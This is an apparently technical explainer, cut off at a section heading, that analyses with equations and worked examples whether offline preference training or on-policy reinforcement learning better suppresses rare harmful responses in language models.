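# Do rare harmful behaviours survive offline preference training, and does on-policy training remove them?

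## Offline and on-policy preference training, and what counts as a rare behaviour

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict large amounts of text and, usually, has had supervised training on good example answers. Developers collect judgements about which of several responses people prefer, and use them to train the model to give more of the preferred kind. Much of a model's safety training also happens at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists the attempt to make models both helpful and harmless among their early successes.

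Offline preference training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while on-policy training uses responses that the current version of the model produces during training. It is hard to tell whether the choice between them matters for harmful behaviour that a model shows only very rarely, because the methods differ in more than the source of their data.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

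A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, explain:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

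Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Nearly every individual response is therefore rare, including the harmless ones, so a behaviour has to be defined as a set of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a poison. The probability of the behaviour on a given prompt $x$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the responses $y$ in that set. The usual output layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens,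 training can make a behaviour very improbable but cannot rule it out.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way of collecting them. Developers draw two responses from the model they are about to train and show both to a human labeller, who chooses the preferred response ($y_w$) over the dispreferred one ($y_l$). Training starts from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which often also generates the responses in the pairs.

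To turn choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r^*$ and the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the labeller picks each one half the time, and with a gap of 2 the labeller picks the better response 88% of the time. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a second network, usually built from the language model. Developers fit it to the labels by maximising $\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$ over the pairs. It can then score any response, including responses that no human has read.

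On-policy methods depend on that last property. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the reward model, not people, scores the fresh responses in on-policy training. If the labelled pairs contain no example of a rare harm, the reward model's score for that harm is an extrapolation, and fresh sampling does not correct it.

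### Three families of training

The simplest family is weighted likelihood training. It is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses, except that each response carries a weight. In its offline form, with responses drawn from the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ F(x, y) \, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big], \qquad F(x, y) \geq 0$$

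where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $F$ is the weighting function. Supervised training on preferred responses gives weight 1 to the preferred response in each pair and 0 to the other. Best-of-N draws $N$ responses to a prompt, scores them and trains on the best, so that the winner has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps every response and sets $F = \exp(r_\phi(x, y)/\beta)$, where the constant $\beta$ controls how steeply the weight rises with reward. At $\beta = 1$, a response that scores 2 points below another still gets about 14% of its weight. No weight is ever negative, so the objective contains no term that lowers the probability of a chosen response. A bad response can lose probability only as a side effect of others gaining it.

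Contrastive training adds such a term. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big) \Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \big( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

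where the average runs over the preference pairs. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered a response relative to the reference model, and the loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Its gradient has one part that raises $y_w$ and another that lowers $y_l$, both multiplied by a factor that is large when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss sees only the gap between the two responses. It can therefore improve while the preferred response itself becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

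In on-policy reinforcement learning the model writes its own training responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The expectation is now over $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained, instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as in the weighted likelihood formula. The second term penalises drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say this is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model being trained might settle on a few high-scoring answers.

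REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ \bar{r}_\phi(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{r}_\phi$ is the reward after normalisation over a batch of samples. (Tajwar and colleagues print the step with a minus sign, but climbing towards higher reward needs a plus.) Normalisation makes the reward of a below-average response negative, and the step then pushes that response down. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the same idea but takes several steps on each batch of responses. To keep this safe it filters out responses whose probability has moved too far from what it was when the model produced them.

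### Three choices that a comparison can mix up

Suppose an experimenter trains one copy of a model by supervised learning on preferred responses and another with PPO, and the PPO copy turns out less harmful. The two methods differ in the source of the responses, and PPO also adds a negative gradient, a training term that directly lowers the probability of particular responses. If the theory is right, they also minimise different measures of distance from the ideal model. The experimenter cannot tell from this result alone which difference made the PPO copy less harmful.

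Preference data can be on-policy to varying degrees. Zhao and colleagues distinguish offline from online training by whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing, and off-policy from on-policy training by who produced the responses. A dataset drawn from the reference model is on-policy for the first update and becomes stale as the model being trained moves away from the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues varied this staleness by drawing more responses before each refresh or by taking more gradient steps on the same responses. Datasets such as UltraFeedback are at the off-policy extreme because their responses come from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such datasets may have poor coverage, meaning that they don't represent the responses the model could give. A rare bad response peculiar to the model in training may not appear in them at all.

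A method's data source and its use of a negative gradient can vary independently, and Tajwar and colleagues sort the common methods by both. The table includes two methods not mentioned so far. IPO is closely related to DPO but uses a different loss. ReST repeatedly samples from the model, keeps the best responses and trains on them.

| Method | Source of responses | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
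| Supervised training on preferred responses | fixed dataset | no |
| Offline best-of-N, offline RWR | fixed dataset | no |
| DPO, IPO | fixed dataset | yes |
| ReST, on-policy RWR, on-policy best-of-N | current model, in batches | no |
| REINFORCE, PPO | current model | yes |

The middle rows are the useful ones for separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. DPO and supervised training on the same pairs differ only in the loss, while on-policy and offline RWR use the same weighting on different data. PPO and supervised training, probably the comparison most people have in mind, differ in both loss and data, so comparing them can't show which one caused a change.

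### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The distance in question is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric. Write $\pi_*$ for the target, the distribution that training aims at. Lambert gives the two directions as

$$\text{forward:} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_*} \big[ \log \pi_*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

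$$\text{reverse:} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_*(y \mid x) \big]$$

Forward KL averages over the target distribution, so it penalises the model for missing any response that the target gives weight to. If the target puts positive probability on a response and the model puts none, the divergence is infinite, which is why *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direction zero-avoiding as well as mass-covering. Reverse KL averages over the model's distribution, so it penalises the model for producing responses that are unlikely under the target, but only slightly for leaving out responses that the target gives weight to.

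Suppose the target gives a behaviour a probability of 1% and the model gives it one in a million. The forward KL divergence is then about 0.08 and the reverse about 0.01. As the model's probability falls further towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit while the reverse stays at about 0.01. But the forward penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the target's probability and the model's, and it is proportional to the target's probability. If the target gives the behaviour one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion, the forward divergence is only about 0.000006. Forward KL therefore penalises the loss of a rare response, but the penalty is tiny when the response is very rare.

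Textbooks usually explain the contrast between forward and reverse KL using a target with two separate peaks and a model that can form only one, such as a single bell curve. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through this case. Under forward KL, the best bell curve is centred at the mean of the whole target and is wide enough to span both peaks, so it also puts probability in the valley between them. Under reverse KL, the best curve sits on one peak, has roughly that peak's width and misses the other. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak. If the large peak represents ordinary helpful answers and the small one a harmful habit, the example shows why people expect the two directions to treat the habit differently.

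It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The account assumes a model too simple to match its target, but a large network can form many peaks. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), which concerns control policies built on expressive generative models, repeats the standard account but adds that such models may weaken both tendencies. Tajwar and colleagues study a distribution over categories that can match its target exactly. In that setting, minimising either divergence should produce the same final distribution, and any difference would be in how the distribution changes during training. Such a difference matters because developers normally stop training before either divergence reaches zero.

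### The shared goal and its optimum

Averaged over the model's responses, the log-ratio in the reinforcement learning objective is itself a KL divergence, this time from the reference model. The objective can therefore be written as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

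This is the KL-regularised goal. Tajwar and colleagues take it as the common aim of all the methods in the table, and it has an exact solution:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives the formula by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns maximising into minimising, and moving the reward into the logarithm. This leaves the reverse KL from $\pi$ to the distribution above, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the solution is $\pi = \pi_*$. Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where $Z(x)$ cancels.

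An exponential is never zero, so the optimum never sets a probability to zero where the reference model had a positive one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary and presents it as a guarantee against collapse onto a few outputs, but it also means that any harmful output the reference model could produce keeps some probability. Suppose the reference model produces a harmful behaviour in one response in a thousand, and the reward model scores every harmful response 1 point below every harmless one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum reduces the rate to about one in 22 million. With $\beta = 0.5$, it reduces the rate only to about one in 7,400. If the reward model instead gives harmful and harmless responses the same score, the rate stays at one in a thousand. These figures are the same for offline and on-policy training, because they describe the optimum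 that either would reach if it fully succeeded.

The optimum multiplies the reference probabilities, and from this *SAGE* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, infers two tendencies, mode sharpening and low-density suppression. They are unwelcome in that setting because they keep unusual but correct lines of reasoning out of reach, but someone worried about unusual harmful responses might hope for the same suppression. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues against relying on such labels. The regulariser helps to determine the shape of the target as well as the divergence being minimised, and with weak regularisation and equal rewards both KL directions tend to specify concentrated targets. By that argument, predicting what happens to a rare response requires knowing the reward, the reference model and $\beta$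 as well as the direction of the divergence.

### Two senses of "rare"

A behaviour can be rare because ordinary prompts seldom produce it, or because the prompts that often produce it are themselves rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure for each sense. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it counts only queries that routinely produce the behaviour.

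The two can produce the same total. A model that gives dangerous advice once in every million responses, whatever the prompt, produces about a thousand such responses over a billion queries. So does a model that always gives the advice when a query contains some odd phrase, if one query in a million contains it. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their formula for aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when each of $n$ queries gets one response, is

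$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big( 1 - p_i \big)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. With every $p_i$ at one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching the behaviour even once. A test of a million queries has a 63% chance.

Real behaviours are often a mixture. Jones and colleagues found many queries with small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including requests that the model nearly always refuses, and they stress that the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They computed the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model, without having to sample it, then extrapolated from the ten highest scores in a small test. In their misuse experiments, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a developer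 decide whether to release a model, but too coarse to detect a modest difference between two training methods.

The two senses of rarity raise different problems for training. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt, 100,000 samples from the reference model will most likely contain no instance of it, and neither will the first 100,000 responses of an on-policy run. A negative gradient acts directly only on responses in the batch. If the behaviour instead depends on an unusual prompt, the training prompts may not include one that triggers it. On-policy training keeps drawing new responses, but in the objectives above it uses the same prompts as offline training. If none of those prompts triggers the behaviour, it appears in neither method's training data, and any change in it comes from generalisation from other cases.

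### The suspicion

Tajwar and colleagues proved that offline weighted likelihood training minimises a forward KL divergence, and that on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a regularised reverse KL to the optimal policy. They were studying which methods reach high reward fastest, not harmful behaviour. But forward KL is usually described, as in *Revisiting Generative Policies*, as tending to cover all the modes of its target, "including those with low probability mass". This raises a safety concern, because a rare harmful habit of the reference model is a mode with low probability mass. Offline supervised training should therefore preserve it, while on-policy training should remove it.

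Even the ideal policy keeps some probability on every response the reference model could give, so "squeeze out" can only mean making a behaviour rarer. The testable form of this suspicion is that when two copies of one reference model learn from the same preferences, offline weighted likelihood training leaves a rare harmful behaviour near its original rate, while on-policy training makes it far rarer.

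## The 2024 proof about weighted likelihood training, and what the weights do

The suspicion that rare harmful behaviours survive offline preference training rests on the forward KL result of Tajwar and colleagues (Lemma 6.3). However, mode-covering training favours keeping a harmful mode only if the target distribution contains one. The lemma's short proof gives a formula for that target.

### The proof

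The starting point is the weighted likelihood objective with its sign changed, which makes it a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, F(x, y) \, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big]$$

The lemma assumes that no weight is negative and that every prompt has at least one response with a positive weight. For a fixed prompt, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, F(x, y)$ are then non-negative numbers, but in general they don't sum to one. Dividing each by their total turns them into a probability distribution:

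$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, F(x, y)}{Z_F(x)}, \qquad Z_F(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, F(x, y)$$

The next step replaces each product in the loss by $Z_F(x) \, \tilde{\pi}(y \mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\log \tilde{\pi}$ inside the sum then splits the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ Z_F(x) \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ Z_F(x) \, H\big( \tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

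$H$ is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is. $H$ depends on the reference model and the weights but not on $\theta$, so training can reduce the loss only through the first part. That part is a forward KL divergence between the target $\tilde{\pi}$ and the model, in which each prompt counts in proportion to $Z_F(x)$. A model flexible enough to match the target on every prompt reaches the minimum at $\pi_\theta = \tilde{\pi}$.

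The divergence in the proof is against $\tilde{\pi}$, which depends on the weights the developer chose. This target matches the optimum of the KL-regularised goal only for one family of weights, so the proof doesn't establish that the divergence is "against the optimal policy", as Tajwar and colleagues describe it when they introduce the lemma. "Mode-covering" therefore means covering the modes of $\tilde{\pi}$, and the weights determine how far a mode of the reference model carries over to it.

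### How much of a mode survives

$Z_F(x)$ is the average weight of a response drawn from the reference model. Dividing the target by the reference probability gives

$$\frac{\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{F(x, y)}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} [F(x, y')]}$$

A response gains probability if its weight is above average and loses it if its weight is below average. It disappears from the target only if its weight is exactly zero.

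The same holds for a behaviour, meaning a set of responses. Its probability is multiplied by the average weight inside the set divided by the average weight overall. If a rule gives weight zero to 98% of the harmful responses and weight one to everything else, the probability of a harmful response falls from 1% to about 0.02%. The remaining harmful responses would be the ones the reward model scores as harmless, which may make them the worst ones to keep.

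If the weight depends only on the response itself, the frequencies of two behaviours with the same weight shrink by nearly the same factor, even if one appears once in a hundred responses and the other once in a million. So the lemma doesn't imply that a behaviour survives because it is rare.

### Three responses under six weighting rules

A made-up example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and C is harmful. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their rewards are 2, 1 and −3.

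With weights of $\exp(r)$, the products are 0.60 × 7.39 = 4.43 for A, 0.39 × 2.72 = 1.06 for B and 0.01 × 0.050 = 0.0005 for C. They add up to 5.49, so C's share of the target is 0.0005 / 5.49, or about 0.009%. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation with different weights.

| Weighting rule (illustration) | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
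| Equal weights | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| $\exp(r)$ | 80.7% | 19.3% | about 0.009% |
| $\exp(r/5)$ | 65.0% | 34.6% | about 0.4% |
| Keep only responses with $r > 0$ | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0 |
| Preferred member of a Bradley-Terry pair | 71.4% | 28.6% | about 0.03% |
| The same, with 5% of labels flipped | 70.3% | 29.6% | about 0.13% |

All six rules satisfy the lemma, so all six are offline, supervised and mode-covering. Yet C's share of the target ranges from its full original probability to zero. Knowing that a method minimises a forward KL divergence is therefore not enough to predict C's share.

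The second and third rows differ only in the temperature $\beta$ in $\exp(r/\beta)$. C scores 5 points below A, so the weights multiply the ratio of C to A by $\exp(-5/\beta)$. This reduces the ratio about 150-fold at $\beta = 1$ but less than threefold at $\beta = 5$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives an example with a much lower temperature, $\beta = 0.001$, which it describes as common in reinforcement learning. If two equally likely responses have rewards that differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

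A low temperature can make C more likely if the reward model scores it too high. Suppose that no labelled pair contained anything like C and the reward model wrongly gives it 2.5, slightly above A's score. With $\beta = 1$, C's share of the target rises from 1% to about 2.2%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to about 71%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that a rarer, higher-scoring response is as probable as a more common one when the temperature equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in log reference probability. Here that temperature is 0.5 / 4.09, or about 0.12. Below it, C is more probable than A in the target.

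The last two rows of the table need one more step, because whether a response gets weight 1 depends on which response the labeller compares it with. The log-likelihood of a response doesn't depend on its opponent, so it is legitimate to average over opponents and use the result as the weight:

$$F(x, y) = 2 \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) \, \sigma\big( r(x, y) - r(x, z) \big)$$

The factor of 2 arises because the response can be either member of the pair. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers C to A 0.7% of the time and to B 1.8% of the time. When both responses are C, C wins whichever one the labeller picks. Averaged over opponents, C's weight is 0.032, so C makes up 0.032% of the target. About a third of that share comes from pairs in which both responses were harmful, and better labelling would not reduce it.

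Label noise has a larger effect. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, the weight $F$ becomes $(1 - 2\varepsilon) F + 2\varepsilon$. With 5% of labels flipped, C's weight rises from 0.032 to 0.129, and its share of the target quadruples. Because the term $2\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the reward, a 5% flip rate leaves C with at least a tenth of its original probability, however bad it is. Real labelling errors are unlikely to be this uniform. Labellers probably make fewer mistakes about blatantly dangerous answers than about subtly wrong ones, in which case subtle harms would survive supervised training on preferred responses better than blatant ones.

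### Reinforcement learning can have the same target

With the weights of reward-weighted regression, $F(x, y) = \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$, the target in the lemma is the optimum $\pi_*$ of the KL-regularised objective at the same $\beta$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) states as a proposition that reward-weighted supervised training is the forward-KL projection of the reinforcement learning optimum onto the distributions that the model can represent. This projection is the representable distribution closest to the optimum in forward KL, so it is the optimum itself if the model can represent it.

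The idea predates its application to chat models. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), on reinforcement learning for control, derived a target with exponential weights and fitted a policy to it by supervised regression. For language models, Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that KL-regularised reinforcement learning approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They recommended separating two problems that are conflated in the language of reinforcement learning: defining the distribution the model should have, and approximating it.

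The weights define the target, and the direction of the KL divergence affects how training approximates it. At the same $\beta$, offline reward-weighted regression and on-policy reinforcement learning have the same target but minimise different divergences. In the example, if both methods reach the target, C has a probability of 0.009% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.4% at $\beta = 5$. The lemma alone therefore gives no reason to expect a difference at convergence, though the two methods may approach the target at different speeds.

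This holds only when both methods use the same temperature. A model trained with reward-weighted regression at $\beta = 5$ would retain far more of C than one trained with PPO at $\beta = 0.1$. That difference would come from the temperature, because reward-weighted regression at $\beta = 0.1$ has the same near-zero target as PPO.

Fan claims the equivalence only for the target and doesn't claim that practical reinforcement learning reaches it. He also describes PPO-style training as an approximation to the same forward-KL projection. This is harder to accept, because the usual reinforcement learning objective amounts to a reverse KL divergence. For a flexible model, the difference between forward and reverse KL matters only if training stops short of the target.

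Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight language models, leave this open. A PPO-style method and GRPO, another common on-policy method, made nearly identical updates when the sampled responses overlapped well with the target, but not when the overlap was poor. Both are reinforcement learning methods, so the result is only weak evidence about supervised training. In a separate test, a reward-weighted objective performed about as well as standard baselines, but average performance wouldn't show what happened to one response in a hundred.

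### When on-policy training changes the target

Some on-policy methods have a different target, and it isn't always a safer one. A developer could replace the usual penalty with the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, while still sampling from the current model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the optimum for that case:

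$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x, y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a bad response now falls in inverse proportion to $\Lambda - r$ instead of exponentially. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, $\Lambda$ is about 2.77 and C keeps 0.17%. That is about 19 times what offline training with $\exp(r)$ weights would leave. The case isn't purely hypothetical, because the paper notes that some methods, including GRPO, may have ended up estimating the forward divergence when their designers meant to use the reverse one.

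Repeated sampling can move the target the other way. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses the iterative version of the method, in which each round collects new data from the latest policy and fits a new policy to it by weighted supervised learning. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by its expected return and renormalises. For a language model with any fixed weighting function $F$, each round multiplies the probability of a response by its weight in the same way. If every round fits its target exactly, the distribution after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, F(x, y)^k$. Five rounds with weights of $\exp(r/5)$ therefore have the same effect as one round with $\exp(r)$, and they reduce C from 1% to 0.009%. After ten rounds, C is about 0.00007%.

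Every round minimises a forward KL divergence, and none contains a negative gradient. The on-policy version still suppresses C much further than the offline version because it applies the weights in every round, while offline training applies them once. An offline developer could get the same target by raising the weights to the power $k$ at the start, as long as the original dataset contained enough of the responses that the later rounds would have favoured.

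This also complicates the companion result of Tajwar and colleagues, Lemma 6.1, which extends the reverse KL claim from on-policy reinforcement learning to on-policy weighted likelihood training. The proof starts by assigning both methods the KL-regularised loss, which is correct for PPO with a KL penalty. For repeated reward weighting with no separate penalty, this loss is an assumption, and the calculation above suggests that the assumption holds for a limited number of rounds at best, because the target keeps sharpening.

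### Absolute and relative filters

The filter at $r > 0$ is the only rule in the table that removes C entirely, because it rejects C regardless of the other samples. Best-of-N compares the $N$ responses with each other and keeps the best one, even if it is bad.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution that best-of-N produces. Let $G(y)$ be the probability that one sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $G^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then, assuming that no two responses have the same reward,

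$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = G(y \mid x)^N - G^-(y \mid x)^N$$

The first term is the chance that all $N$ samples score no higher than $y$, and the second is the chance that they all score strictly lower. For the worst response, the second term is zero because nothing scores below it. If the worst response has reference probability $p$, it is selected with probability $p^N$, the chance that all $N$ samples are that response. In an example from Beirami and colleagues with two equally likely responses, the worse one is selected with probability $1/2^N$. The same reasoning applies to a whole behaviour if the reward model ranks every harmful response below every harmless one.

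For a response that is rare on a given prompt, $p^N$ is tiny. Best-of-2 would leave C with a probability of 0.01%, and best-of-4 with one in 100 million. Unlike with exponential weighting, the size of the reward gap makes no difference, so C would keep the same probability whether its reward were −300 or just below B's. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) makes the comparison exact when individual responses are very unlikely. The weight of a response under best-of-N is then $N P^{N-1}$, where $P$ is the share of reference responses that score no higher. This weight can equal $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$ for every response only if the reward is a multiple of the logarithm of $P$, plus a constant. Otherwise best-of-N and reinforcement learning have different targets.

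Relative filters do much worse with behaviour that is rare because its trigger is rare. Suppose that on some unusual prompt the reference model gives a harmful response with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, and that the rewards are −3 and 2. The harmful response makes up 66% of the target under best-of-4 and 19% under best-of-16. In preference pairs, both responses are harmful 81% of the time, and supervised training on the preferred one then teaches a harmful response however careful the labeller was. Weights of $\exp(r)$ reduce the harmful share to about 6%, because they depend on how bad the response is and not only on its rank.

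An absolute filter removes the harmful responses on this prompt too, but it may leave no responses to train on. If a developer draws four samples, there is a 66% chance that all four are harmful and the filter discards them all. The lemma's second condition excludes this case for the full distribution, but a small sample can easily violate it.

Exponential weights have a similar weakness because the divergence on each prompt is multiplied by $Z_F(x)$, the average weight for that prompt. This average is 0.78 on the unusual prompt, where the model behaves worst, and 5.49 in the three-response example, so the unusual prompt counts about one-seventh as much in the loss. The difference has no effect if the model can match its target on every prompt, but a model that has to trade off between prompts will give up accuracy on the one with the lowest weight.

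Subtracting a baseline changes how much each prompt counts in training. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* subtracts the average reward in each situation before taking the exponential. Fan points out that this subtraction cancels in the normalisation, so the target for each prompt stays the same. But the unusual prompt now counts about eight times as much as the ordinary one, instead of seven times less. Two developers could therefore use the same $\beta$, rewards and responses and still give very different weight to the prompt that triggers the harm, depending on whether they subtract a baseline.

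### What a finite dataset adds

The lemma averages over every response that the reference model could give. A real dataset contains $M$ of them, and the loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} F(x_i, y_i) \, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first difficulty is that the good responses may be missing. In ten samples from the unusual prompt, there is a 35% chance that none is a refusal. All the weights are then equal and positive, so they cancel, and the best fit to the data is a model that gives the harmful response every time. The full distribution had a target of 6%. Even if one refusal does appear, nearly all the information about the target comes from that one sample. Fan measures this with the effective sample size, a standard statistic for weighted data:

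$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big( \sum_i w_i \big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. With nine harmful responses and one refusal it is about 1.1, so ten samples are worth little more than one. Fan argues that no choice of optimiser can repair this, and that the remedy is a supervised warm-up which makes the good responses common enough to sample.

The harmful response may also be missing from the dataset. If C has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples don't include it. A response that is absent or has a weight of zero has no term of its own in the loss, so the loss is the same, up to a constant factor, whether the developer filtered C out or never sampled it. Filtering out C means the model isn't trained to produce it, but the model isn't trained to avoid it either.

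On a finite dataset, the best fit gives zero probability to every response that wasn't retained, so the zero in the table also applies to almost every harmless answer the model could give. No developer wants that outcome, and training normally stops long before it. Whether rare harmful behaviours survive therefore depends on how the model generalises from the responses it saw to the ones it didn't.

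A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so raising the probabilities of some responses can also raise those of similar responses. If the model instead stored a separate number for each response, raising the probabilities of the observed responses would lower all the others, because probabilities sum to one. Very unlikely responses would then all become less likely at nearly the same rate, whether or not they were harmful.

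Tajwar and colleagues observed this directly. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, using only the preferred response from each pair. They then measured the log-likelihood of both responses in held-out pairs. In both experiments the dispreferred responses also became more likely, although training gave dispreferred responses zero weight. The gap between preferred and dispreferred responses ended close to zero.

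That is good evidence that a zero weight doesn't by itself make a response less likely, but weaker evidence about rare harms. The dispreferred responses in these datasets are mostly worse answers to the same question, and they probably share much of their wording and content with the preferred ones. A dangerous answer shares much less with a refusal, so training on the refusal may well make the dangerous answer less likely. But if the preferred response is a helpful answer to a borderline question, training on it could make a harmful answer in the same style more likely. The lemma describes only the distribution that the weights define, so it can't be used to predict which of these happens.

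## How fast the two objectives remove an unwanted response

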